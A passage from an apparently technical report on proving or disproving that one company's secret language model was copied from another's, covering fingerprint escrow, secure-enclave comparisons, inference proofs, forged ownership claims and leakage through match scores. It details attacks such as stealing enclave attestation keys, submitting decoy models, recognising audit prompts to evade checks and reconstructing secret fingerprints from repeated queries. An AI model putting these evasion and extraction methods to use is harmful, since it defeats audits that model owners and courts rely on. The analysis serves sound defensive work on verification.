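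Developers rarely take that risk voluntarily. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that most outside evaluators struggle to get copies of frontier weights, and that those who succeed tend to have close ties to the developer. They know of no developer that has handed over readable frontier weights just to let an evaluator keep its test questions secret. A court can compel more disclosure than an evaluator can, but the developer would still fight the order.

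The parties also can't repeat the expert's calculation, because each of them would need the other's weights. They can check the expert's competence by adding control pairs of public models with known histories and hiding which pair is in dispute. This would reveal mistakes but not dishonesty, since a dishonest expert could recognise the public models. A second expert working separately would make a false verdict less likely, but one more person could then leak the weights.

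### An escrow for fingerprints

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng propose that owners deposit their models' refusal vectors with a trusted third party. In a dispute, the third party would compute the vectors' similarity in a secure environment and issue a binding verdict. Xu and Sheng haven't tested this arrangement, and they note that the third party would be a single point of failure.

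They suggest counting a similarity score above 0.2 as a match. At that threshold, the agent would recognise even the pruned descendant of Llama-3.1-8B from its full vector, but would miss it if the escrow stored only hashes. There is little reason to store hashes, because the agent keeps the deposits secret anyway and a full vector of 4,096 numbers takes only about 16 kilobytes.

Someone who broke into the escrow would get only a few thousand numbers about each model, far too few to run either one. But the agent never sees the weights, so it can't tell whether a fingerprint is genuine, and the respondent computes its own. Depositing fingerprints early stops an owner from later adjusting its fingerprint to match a rival's, but a copyist knows from the start that it has something to hide and can deposit a false one on the first day.

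Xu and Sheng also describe a mixed arrangement, in which a platform keeps a registry of approved models' fingerprints. When a suspicious service appears, a regulator demands temporary access to its weights and computes the fingerprint itself. The claimant discloses only a fingerprint, but the respondent has to open its whole model, so a regulator would need good grounds for suspicion before demanding access.

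### Coslett's three tiers

An enclave can compute a fingerprint without the owner's help, which removes the main weakness of escrow. Anthony Coslett of Fall Risk AI, a company with patents pending on related methods, has tried this. *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity* (Coslett, 2026) argues that checking a program's credentials doesn't show which model is computing. An earlier paper in the series, *Provenance Generalization and Verification Scaling for Neural Network Forensics*, proposes three tiers of evidence.

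In the lowest tier, the owner commits to a fingerprint and proves, without revealing it, that it lies within a distance the verifier has set from a public reference point. Coslett has built this tier, but the verifier must still trust the owner to have measured the model honestly.

In the middle tier, an enclave makes the measurement and the hardware attests to it. Coslett took 1,536 measurements of six models inside an enclave with an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, and none failed. The setup linked the attestations of the main processor and the graphics processor so a verifier could tell they belonged together. Switching on the H100's protected mode didn't change the fingerprints.

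The highest tier would replace the hardware with a zero-knowledge proof of the whole measurement. Coslett presents this as an open problem and has published in advance which results would count as failure.

The trial shows that an enclave can measure fingerprints reliably, but it doesn't show how often a disguised copy would go undetected. Coslett's fingerprints also come from a model's outputs, using the gaps between the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. When Coslett trained students to imitate a teacher, all 14 that had trained long enough moved towards the teacher's fingerprint. A match could therefore result from distillation, so a dispute over descent needs a test of the weights.

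### An enclave comparison from start to finish

Trask and Messing's team designed their enclave procedure for safety tests, in which one company brings a secret model and an evaluator brings secret questions. It needs only small changes for two secret models:

1. **Both parties inspect the program.** The comparison program is public and fixes the test, the threshold and the form of the answer. Each party builds it from the source code and computes its hash. If the build is reproducible, everyone gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash.
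2. **A third party starts the enclave.** It rents or owns the machine and can switch it off, but it gets no other privileges.
3. **Both parties check the attestation.** Each sends the enclave a fresh random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, the hashes of all the loaded software, and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The number shows that the report isn't an old one. Each party verifies the signature and compares the hashes with its own.
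4. **Both parties release their weights.** Each owner encrypts its weights with a new key, encrypts that key with the enclave's public key, and sends both. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. **The program checks the inputs.** It computes each model's commitment again and stops if the result differs from the one the owner published earlier.
6. **The test runs.**
7. **Only the answer leaves.** The program sends out a yes or no, with an attestation that ties the answer to the program and the two commitments.
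8. **The enclave shuts down.** The chip destroys the key to the encrypted memory, so nobody can read anything left there.

A neutral party or sealed hardware can use an ordinary hash to check that the input weights match the commitments, whereas joint computation needed zero-knowledge proofs and masked sums. The hash doesn't show that the respondent's customers use the committed weights.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a similar audit procedure that publishes the attestation in a public log. In a lineage dispute, a court could use the log entry years later to check which program produced the verdict and for which commitments, without seeing either model.

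#### Why heavy tests become practical

Inside the enclave, the program works on readable numbers. For two models the size of Llama-2-7B, a standard matching algorithm takes at most about 11,008³ steps, or 1.3 trillion, to pair up the hidden units of one block. The enclave program can act directly on the result of each comparison in the algorithm, whereas a secure computation has to hide the result, either by doing the work for every possible outcome or by concealing which one it follows. Nvidia says the H100's protected mode slows computation by less than 5%.

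This freedom creates a small leak, because the company hosting the machine can see how long the program runs, and matching takes longer for some pairs of models than for others. The program should therefore release its answer only at a fixed time.

Matching hidden units by their weights requires only the weight matrices, so the whole program can be public. The double-matching test also has to run both models, and the code that runs a model may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each owner redact the sensitive parts of its code. Software in the enclave checks that the redacted parts use only approved operations, such as adding or multiplying matrices, which can't send data out. Schnabl and colleagues run the model in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the enclave, so that malicious code can't tamper with the result, and a respondent's model should run in one too.

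### Enclave evaluations so far

Nobody appears to have used an enclave to test whether one company's secret model descends from another's, but several groups have used enclaves to evaluate single models.

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined ran a small trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how they used an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud to test GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

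The first trial with real secrets followed in 2026, when Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested it on unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it on its own questions. The AVERI test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the responses either.

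The technical report *Double Blind Evals* lists several gaps in this protection. Google's software contained proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI accepted this setup knowing that some code was uninspected, but a company that accused Google of theft probably wouldn't, and it would have good reason to insist on another company's cloud.

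Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights rounded to four bits, in an Amazon enclave that had no access to a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave cost 48 times as much as the graphics processor, mostly because it ran on an ordinary processor. Using the enclave lowered the speed by only about 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second.

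In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected mode didn't support several graphics processors at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between graphics processors, so a model can stay protected while spread across several of them. Trask and colleagues say that clusters of many machines are still a goal for future work. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

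### Physical attacks

In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks on enclaves, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both require physical access to the machine, because the attacker must insert a small device between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the TEE.fail device costs under $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts and works on current Intel and AMD enclaves. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* notes that the attacker must also take over the machine's operating system, but a dishonest host already controls it.

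Both attacks exploit a weakness in how the chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so patterns in memory traffic reveal information about the contents (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

An attacker can use TEE.fail to steal the keys that sign attestations, which may be worse than reading one machine's memory. With a stolen key, the attacker could run the comparison on an unprotected computer and send both parties an attestation that looks genuine. The parties would then hand over their weights, and the attacker could choose the verdict. The stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, because it relies on the main processor's enclave.

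A cloud provider with physical access to the chips Trask and colleagues used could break an enclave's guarantees alone. Their claim that the provider would have to collude with the chip maker is too optimistic for those chips.

Intel and AMD published advisories but said their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, likewise assumes that customers trust the host not to attack the hardware, even though they don't trust the software it runs. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large models on Intel and Nvidia hardware, also excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Sakurai doesn't expect a hardware solution soon. An earlier Intel design resisted such attacks by changing the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was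 slow.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a 2026 attack that uses only software to extract the secret from which AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys. The parties to a dispute should refuse attestations from those chips.

#### Proving where the machine is

Until the chips improve, the best defence is to use a machine that no attacker can physically reach. An ordinary attestation identifies the chip but not the building it is in. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that manages a data centre supplies this information by reading the unique number of each chip there and signing a certificate for it. Before releasing any weights, the claimant and respondent check that the number in the attestation matches a certificate from an organisation they trust. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere fails this check,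 because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's number. The check takes about 5 milliseconds.

Intel offers a similar system for its own chips, and AMD has one intended for cloud providers. None of these systems protects against the staff of the trusted data centre, and Sakurai explicitly leaves such attackers out of scope.

The machine should therefore never be on the claimant's or the respondent's premises. A lineage test is also short enough to allow stricter precautions than a cloud service could maintain. Representatives of both companies could inspect the machine beforehand, seal the room and watch it until the enclave shuts down.

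### Dependence on the chip maker

Even in a guarded room, the parties depend on the company that made the processor. That company puts a secret into each chip during manufacture and issues the certificates used to verify the chip's signatures. If it misused or lost control of its certification keys, a fake enclave could look genuine. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, customers also have to trust that the silicon contains no backdoors and that the firmware has no exploitable flaws. Chip makers often check the attestations as well. The AI company Cohere documents a system in which an Nvidia service checks the graphics processor and an Intel service issues the signed token for the main processor.

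Trask and colleagues reply that every customer gets the same closed firmware, so a cloud operator can't use a special version against one victim. This protects against the operator but not against a chip maker with a stake in the dispute, so a company that designs its own chips shouldn't supply the hardware for its own case.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers. They point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because one broken enclave can leak them. For example, suppose two enclaves each have an independent 5% chance of being insecure. If the parties accept a verdict only when both enclaves agree, an attacker has to control both to falsify it, and the chance that both are insecure is 0.25%. But the chance that at least one is insecure, and could leak both models, is 9.75%.

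The parties could reduce the risk of a leak by splitting the weights into random-looking shares and sending one share to each of two enclaves. An attacker would then have to break both enclaves to get the weights. But the enclaves would have to compare the models by secure computation, which would make optimal matching slow again.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an evaluation environment that doesn't rely on any one chip maker. The two sides never have to trust the same digital component. One side enters secret evidence that it committed to earlier, and the other receives only a disclosure in an agreed format. Repeated computation and cross-checks provide the security. The proposal is for verifying how someone uses AI chips, but a similar environment might suit rival states that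 wouldn't accept each other's hardware.

### A target for thieves

A site that holds two frontier models is a more valuable target for a thief than either company's own servers, and its security may be weaker. The risk is greatest with a neutral expert, who might keep both sets of weights in readable form for months in case of an appeal. An enclave holds them only while the test runs. If there is an appeal, the owners can send the weights again, and the commitments will show that they are the same ones.

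The owners can also send less of each model, because hidden-unit matching produces a separate p-value for each block and a few blocks may be enough. In Llama-2-7B, the test needs one matrix of about 45 million weights per block. Four of these matrices make up less than 3% of the model, and a thief who stole them couldn't run the model. The parties should draw the blocks at random after both have committed to their weights, so that a copyist can't prepare only those blocks.

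Renumbering the hidden units defeats that test, so the parties may need double matching instead, which reveals more. To get the values inside the fourth block, the program has to run the token embeddings and the first four blocks, about 14% of the model. A copyist who expected the test to stop there might retrain those blocks from scratch, but a test deeper in the model would require most of its weights.

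Another option is to measure each model in a separate enclave at a separate site and bring together only the fingerprints, as in Coslett's middle tier, so that no site holds both models. If the hardware is sound, the attestations show that the fingerprints are genuine. This works for the invariant terms and refusal vectors, but not for optimal matching.

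## Checking that the submitted weights are the weights in use

Suppose the respondent stole the claimant's model and serves a fine-tuned copy to customers. Before the test, it trains a much smaller model from scratch, commits to this decoy and submits it. Every method described so far then works correctly and clears the respondent. A zero-knowledge proof correctly shows that the fingerprint comes from the committed weights. In a joint computation, the respondent's sketch matches its commitment and the score is close to zero. An enclave confirms the hash, and a neutral expert sees an honestly trained model. Even a proof of training would succeed, because the respondent did train the decoy from a random start.

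These results are all correct, because the decoy doesn't descend from the claimant's model. But nobody has tested the model that does descend from it, so the respondent also has to show that its service runs the committed weights.

### Inference proofs

Zeng and colleagues call this trick a substitution attack. In their solution, the developer first publishes a commitment to its weights. The public can then request inference proofs, which show that the service's responses came from those weights. A developer serving a different model can't produce these proofs.

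*NanoZK* builds such a proof layer by layer:

1. The provider publishes the Merkle root of its weights.
2. An auditor sends a prompt. The provider runs the model and commits to the hidden values after each layer.
3. For each layer, the provider proves that the committed weights turn the previous layer's values into the next ones.
4. The auditor checks every proof, and checks that each layer starts from the values with which the previous layer ended.

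The auditor learns neither the weights nor the hidden values. For a model with 32 layers, the chance that a false output passes is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. *NanoZK* also describes an audit that takes less computation because it checks only the most sensitive layers, but a respondent could then tamper with the others.

The proof shows that a given set of weights, run on a given prompt, produces a given list of scores, one for every possible next token. Most services then draw the token at random, with better odds for higher scores. The decoy could therefore have written almost any text that the stolen model produces, even if it was unlikely to. To close this gap, the provider could commit to a random seed in advance, derive its draws from that seed, and prove that it used them.

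The auditor also shouldn't announce which responses it will check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. It is safer if the provider signs every response and the auditor demands proofs for a random selection of past ones. If 10% of the responses came from another model, 29 proofs would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. If only 1% did, the same chance would require 299 proofs.

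### What an inference proof leaves open

**Internal models.** A company might use a stolen model only to write its own software or to produce training data. Outsiders would then have no responses to demand proofs for. A commitment shows that a model exists but not that it is the company's only one, so the claimant would need other evidence, such as staff testimony or records from the company's machines.

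**Several models behind one service.** Providers may send some requests to a smaller model, or switch models when demand is high. Cai and colleagues note that such switching can be innocent. An honest respondent could therefore fail an audit if it had committed to only one model. It should commit to all the models it uses and label each response with the model that produced it. The lineage test then has to cover every committed model.

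Developers update their models often, and each update needs a new commitment. The respondent could repeat the lineage test each time, or prove that the new version is close to the tested one, as in the difference proofs of Shang and colleagues. Each proof should compare the new version with the tested version, because if each version only had to be close to the one before, small changes could add up to a very different model.

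A respondent that expects an accusation can replace the stolen model with a clean one, then honestly prove that every new response came from the clean model. The claimant should therefore collect responses before it accuses anyone, and demand proofs for those. If the responses are unsigned, the respondent can deny having sent them, so it helps to have a neutral witness collect them.

### Checking random paths through the computation

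Full inference proofs are slow because they cover every step of the calculation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a small random part of it instead:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. It answers a query and commits to a record of all the values that the model computed on the way.
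3. The client picks a random output value, then a random unit that feeds into it, and so on back to the input.
4. For each unit on this path, the provider reveals the unit's value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
5. The client recalculates each unit's value and rejects the response if any of them is wrong.

For example, a unit with the weights 2 and −1 and the inputs 3 and 4 should have the value 2. If the record contains a 5, the check fails.

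Checking isolated units would be less effective than checking a complete path, because related models differ little in their early layers. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version and found that the average difference rose from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. A complete path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the provider can't change.

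They compared their method on Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, the proof system that Zeng and colleagues recommend for this purpose:

| | Full proof (zkLLM) | One random path |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | 388 s | About 6 ms |
| Size | 183 kB | 1.7 MB, or 3.4 MB if the client has only a commitment to the weights |
| Time to verify | 2.36 s | 12 ms |
| Reveals weights | No | Yes, along the path |

In a dispute, the auditor has only the commitment, so the larger size applies.

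The method assumes trace separation, meaning that if two models give substantially different outputs, their internal values also differ in enough places for a random path to find a discrepancy. This is plausible when a provider simply runs a cheaper model and submits that model's record. A respondent accused of theft has reason to try harder, and could run the decoy on the same prompt and change only the score of the token that the stolen model chose. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 possible tokens, so a random path would start at the altered score once in 32,000 attempts. The auditor could always start at the chosen token, but the respondent could then try altering one of the 4,096 values one layer further down.

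Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave security against arbitrary forgeries of language model outputs as an open problem. They tried to forge records by numerical optimisation, and in about 3.5 million path evaluations the difference between the forged values and those of an honest run never fell below 0.37. But the client never sees the honest run and checks only whether the recorded values fit together. If a forger changes one early value and calculates everything after it correctly, most later values will differ from the honest ones, but only one unit will fail the check.

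Checking more paths makes the auditor more likely to catch a change, but it also reveals more weights. To catch one altered value among 4,096 with 95% probability, the auditor needs about 12,300 paths. By then, the provider has revealed the incoming weights of about 95% of the units in that layer. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding the revealed values inside a zero-knowledge proof, which should still be faster than proving the whole computation. Until someone builds that version, the method is better suited to providers with public weights than to disputes over secret ones.

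### Comparing the service's responses with the committed model

If an enclave or a neutral expert already holds the respondent's committed weights for the lineage test, it can also check whether those weights would plausibly have produced the service's responses. This check requires neither inference proofs nor the service's cooperation.

Simple methods are unreliable. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a version with rounded weights, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name also fails, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one. Better methods compare the text with a reference model's output. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents one such method, which requires a faithful copy of the advertised model and is therefore aimed at services that run open-weight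 models.

*API-TAIL* (2026) also needs the reference weights, but it makes more allowance for the different settings that honest providers use. It works in four steps:

1. Run each response through the reference model and add up how surprising the model finds each token.
2. Subtract the expected amount of surprise and divide by its standard deviation. Scores are usually near 0 if the reference model wrote the response.
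3. Find the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its tokens, at which the scores of the whole batch average out to about 0. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
4. Count the responses that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than the reference model itself produces under a range of legitimate settings.

An audit of 200 responses cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a model from a different family wrote 10% of the responses, the method detected it at least 99% of the time. The method was less reliable at detecting closely related models. For one model served by its developer, under ordinary user settings, it never detected the previous version when that version wrote 10% of the responses.

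In these trials, at most a quarter of the responses came from another model. With a decoy, all of them would, and the third step might wrongly attribute part of the difference to an unusual temperature. An examiner should therefore also check whether the fitted temperature is plausible. The respondent could also train the decoy to imitate the stolen model, but a decoy that imitated it well enough would be nearly as good a product, so the respondent would have little reason to keep serving the stolen one.

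A statistical check gives weaker evidence than an inference proof, but it works on responses that the claimant saved before making its accusation. The claimant can collect these responses through ordinary accounts, so the respondent cannot distinguish them from responses to other users.

Cai and colleagues also discuss running the service itself in an enclave, which could attest to the hash of the service's weights with every response. This would bind each response to the commitment with little overhead. However, the respondent would usually own the machine and could use the physical attacks on current enclaves to forge the attestations.

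### Forged claims of parentage

The claimant can cheat too. If it obtains the respondent's weights through a leak, it can fine-tune them for a day and submit the result as its own original model. The test will correctly show that the two models are related, but the claimant's model will be the descendant.

A dated commitment prevents a claimant from forging a parent for the respondent's model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure in which the claimant must have committed to its model and obtained a secure timestamp, for example by posting the commitment on a public bulletin board. The judge rejects the claim if the respondent's commitment has an earlier timestamp. The claimant needs the respondent's weights to make the forgery, but it can't have them before they exist and can't change its own commitment afterwards.

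A commitment's date shows only that someone had the weights by then, not that they trained them. An employee who copied a half-trained model and committed to it before the developer did would have the earlier date. Developers should therefore commit to saved versions throughout training, starting with the random initial weights.

#### Who chooses the test inputs

Dates aren't enough if the claimant also chooses the evidence. Liu and colleagues studied ownership tests that use a trigger set, a list of inputs to which only the owner's model and its copies should give certain answers. They made trigger sets of 100 images that generally fool independently trained models, so an accuser could commit to one before the accused model existed. With a realistic threshold, their false claims succeeded against all six schemes they tested. The claims also succeeded against Amazon's face recognition service,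 which the researchers could only query from outside.

Tests that compare internal values have a similar weakness if they depend on inputs. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) used two unrelated models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, to attack the fingerprint of Zeng and colleagues. They left both models unchanged and searched for a list of tokens that would make the fingerprints match. In each round, they made random substitutions in many lists, kept the lists that gave the most similar fingerprints and combined them. After 100 rounds, the similarity between the encoder's outputs had risen from 28% to 95%, and the dog images generated from those outputs looked alike.

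This search requires running both models, so a claimant couldn't do it against weights it had never seen. The original method also prescribes which tokens to use, so the attack works only if the claimant can break that rule. But the choice of inputs can affect the result even when the claimant isn't trying to manipulate it. Zhang and colleagues also tested REEF, which compares models' internal values on sample texts. Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Pythia-6.9B scored 0.23 on one collection of texts and 0.68 on another.

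Zhang and colleagues use no inputs. Their fingerprint consists of the 256 largest singular values of *W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K from each of the first eight layers, or 4,096 numbers. It classified 99.6% of cases correctly on a benchmark of 65 models, though they chose the threshold that worked best on that benchmark. The rotation that defeated the invariant terms would probably change these numbers too, because the fingerprint also leaves out the learned scale factors.

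It may be simpler for the judge, rather than the claimant, to choose the test inputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge generate them once a dispute arises, so that the dated commitment covers only the model. The same rule suits refusal vectors and double matching, which also need sample text. If the claimant has already prepared its evidence, the judge can try it on several independently trained models and reject it if it flags them too. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another defence, FIT-Print, which ties the owner's test inputs to a signature specific to its model. Zhang and colleagues warn that forging such evidence is harder but still possible.

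### When no dated commitment exists

In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamped commitment. Without such a commitment, an accuser can study the accused model first and make a trigger set that works only on that model. The judge can then no longer expose the forgery by testing the trigger set on independent models.

A claimant without a commitment may have other dated records. If it once released the model publicly, other people will have copies. A cloud company may hold an old backup. Customers may also have saved responses that the claimant's service gave before the respondent's model existed, and an examiner could check whether the submitted weights would plausibly have produced them. Saved responses are weaker evidence, because a forger could train its model on them.

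Versions of the model saved during training would be harder to fake. The claimant could submit them with the training data, and the examiner could rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training to check whether each version leads to the next. A forger would have to invent a whole training history that ended close to the respondent's weights. The reruns can be short, but the examiner has to accept an approximate match because machines round numbers slightly differently.

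If neither party has such records, a positive result shows only that the models are related. A known public ancestor may indicate which model came first, but not reliably enough to prove theft. A court would then have to use other evidence, such as access logs and engineers' testimony, to decide who copied whom.

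## What the similarity result itself gives away

Even if both parties submit the right weights and follow every rule, the test can leak secrets through the protocol or through its result.

A protocol leaks if its messages, running time or memory traffic let a party learn something that isn't in the final result. Cryptography can prevent this. The human fingerprint protocols of Bayatbabolghani and colleagues, for example, are designed to reveal only an accurate match score. But cryptography can't stop the recipient from drawing conclusions from the score, because the protocol exists to deliver it.

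Some protocols reveal the size of the computation by design. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a system for running language models that hides the inputs but openly shows how many comparisons it makes and how large its lookup tables are. In a lineage test, such sizes could expose a model's architecture. Hidden-unit matching on a model like Llama-2-7B would show that it has 32 blocks with 11,008 units each. A sketch avoids this because it has 10,000 numbers whatever the size of the model.

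### From one bit to a published fingerprint

The table lists the possible outputs, from the least to the most revealing.

| Output | Amount released | What the recipient can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One bit | Whether the two models are related |
| Similarity score | One number | Roughly how much further training took place |
| Layer-by-layer table | Hundreds of numbers | How many layers the model has, and which ones its maker reused |
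| Published fingerprint | 512 numbers in the scheme of Zeng and colleagues | How the model relates to every other model, now or later |

#### Scores as evidence of training effort

A similarity score can reveal how extensively a developer modified a base model. Zeng and colleagues compared two descendants of LLaMA-7B with the original. Alpaca, a light fine-tune on instruction-following examples, scored 99.95% on the invariant terms. Chinese-LLaMA, whose makers continued pretraining on Chinese text, scored 93.57%. These scores correspond to angles of 1.8 and 20.7 degrees, so the longer training moved the invariant terms about eleven times as far. A competitor who saw a score of 93.57% could infer that the respondent had done much more than a light fine-tune.

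This inference is only rough. Guanaco, which Zeng and colleagues list as a fine-tune on nearly 600,000 multilingual examples, scored 92.62%, slightly below Chinese-LLaMA.

If both parties built on the same public model, the claimant can learn more. Suppose the claimant owns Guanaco and the respondent owns Chinese-LLaMA. Their joint score is 86.80%. The claimant can compute Guanaco's score against LLaMA-7B, 92.62%, and divide the joint score by it to get 93.7%, almost exactly Chinese-LLaMA's score against LLaMA-7B. If the claimant owned the bilingual model BiLLa instead, the same division would give 93.8%. Zeng and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it works on their figures because the developers changed LLaMA-7B in nearly unrelated directions, so the cosines multiply.

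The p-values from hidden-unit matching reveal less, because they were practically zero for every related pair, however much further training the descendant had. Parties who want a number rather than a yes or no could release the p-value, but report anything below an agreed limit, such as one in a billion, only as below that limit.

#### Layer-by-layer results

Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1-8B with each of the 28 blocks of Llama 3.2-3B, which gave 896 results. They counted any result below 0.0001 as a match. The matches indicate which blocks Meta kept when it pruned the larger model to make the smaller one.

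They then paired the hidden units in one model's first block with those in the other's. Meta had reduced the number of units from 14,336 to 8,192, and the units it kept appear to be spread evenly over the original numbering, though it could have kept just the first 8,192.

Meta had already announced that it pruned the model, but another company might treat such choices as trade secrets. Even the dimensions of the table reveal how many layers each model has. If the claimant names the layers it believes the respondent took, the parties can run the same comparisons privately and release only whether any of those layers matched.

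#### Published fingerprints

A similarity score covers only one pair of models, but anyone can compare a published fingerprint with any model whose weights they have. Zeng and colleagues' encoder is open source, so an outsider could compute fingerprints for all the popular open-weight models and look for the one closest to the published fingerprint. If a company published a fingerprint with every release, outsiders could also see which releases were updates of an existing model and which came from a new training run.

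Zeng and colleagues withhold the invariant terms because these could reveal the model's size and the statistical features and distribution of its weights. For LLaMA-7B, the terms are six 4,096 by 4,096 tables. They hold about 100 million numbers and describe two layers that have about 400 million weights in total.

The tables can leak the model's width. The rank of each table can't exceed that width, so tables of rank 2,048 would suggest a width of 2,048.

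The tables may reveal much more if the model has a public ancestor. The first table is *M*_a = *X W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ *X*ᵀ. Later training barely changes the rare-token embeddings in *X*, so the public ancestor's embeddings approximate them well. If the model's width is 4,096 and *X* is therefore square, an outsider could use these embeddings to undo both multiplications by *X*, provided *X* is also invertible, and recover an approximation of the secret model's *W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ. Small errors in *X* could spoil the result. Nobody appears to have tried this attack.

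The 512 numbers that the encoder produces are far too few to reconstruct a weight matrix.

### Recovering weights with chosen inputs

A party can learn far more from the same protocol by choosing its inputs. Suppose the secret model is the toy parent (3, −1, 2, 0) and the protocol releases the cosine. The attacker submits four "models" that each have a single non-zero weight:

| Attacker's input | Cosine with the secret model |
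|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.802 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.267 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.535 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Each cosine is one of the secret weights divided by √14, the length of the secret vector. After four comparisons, the attacker knows all the weights up to a common scale, in the ratio 3 : −1 : 2 : 0. If the protocol released dot products instead, the attacker would get the weights exactly. Protection against cheating during the computation doesn't prevent this, because the attacker follows the protocol.

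With seven billion weights, the attack would take seven billion comparisons. The scores would also need many digits, because the cosine for a single weight is typically around 0.00001.

Short summaries of a model are much easier to recover. An attacker could reconstruct a 512-number fingerprint from 512 exact scores, or a sketch from 10,000 exact scores, and then compare the result with any number of models, as though the owner had published it.

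### Face recognition as a precedent

Attackers have used match scores in this way against face recognition systems. These systems turn a photograph into a short list of numbers, called a template, and accept a person whose new template is close enough to the stored one. *Privacy & Security Issues Related to Match Scores* (Mohanty et al., 2006) reconstructed templates from the scores of a commercial system that wrongly accepted 1% of strangers. The attack had a 93% chance of breaking in with at most 450 attempts.

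Newer systems keep the templates encrypted even while comparing them. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) describes attacks on systems of this kind with 512-number templates. When a system releases a cosine, 512 scores give 512 linear equations, as in the toy example. When it releases a distance, the attack needs 513 scores. Every reconstructed template was close enough to the original for the system to accept it.

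They also recovered templates from systems that give only a yes or no:

1. Submit templates of other people until the system accepts one. If it accepts 1% of strangers, this takes about 100 attempts.
2. From the accepted template, move in a random direction to a point so far away that the system must reject it.
3. Test the midpoint between the accepted and rejected points, and keep the half in which the answer changes. After 20 rounds, the remaining interval is about a millionth of its original length.
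4. The point found this way lies almost exactly at the threshold distance from the secret template. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 513 such points.
5. Calculate the centre of the sphere on which all these points lie. The centre is the secret template.

This takes about 10,360 answers, with negligible errors. Face images generated from the recovered templates passed the same system more than 98% of the time.

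A follow-up, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026), extended the yes-or-no attack to systems that use the cosine and used knowledge of what real faces look like to reduce the number of attempts. When the system released scores, about 50 well-chosen inputs were enough. When it answered only yes or no, an image generator that kept the solution close to realistic faces cut the attempts from over 10,000 to about 2,000.

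Zeng and colleagues' model fingerprints also have 512 numbers. If two companies compared such fingerprints privately without limiting the number of comparisons, either company could recover the other's fingerprint in the same way.

### Why one-bit answers protect the weights but not the ancestry

A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each contain 112 billion bits, so an attacker with no other information would need at least 112 billion answers to reconstruct them exactly. The method used on face templates would need about 140 billion, which would take nearly 90,000 years at 20 seconds per comparison.

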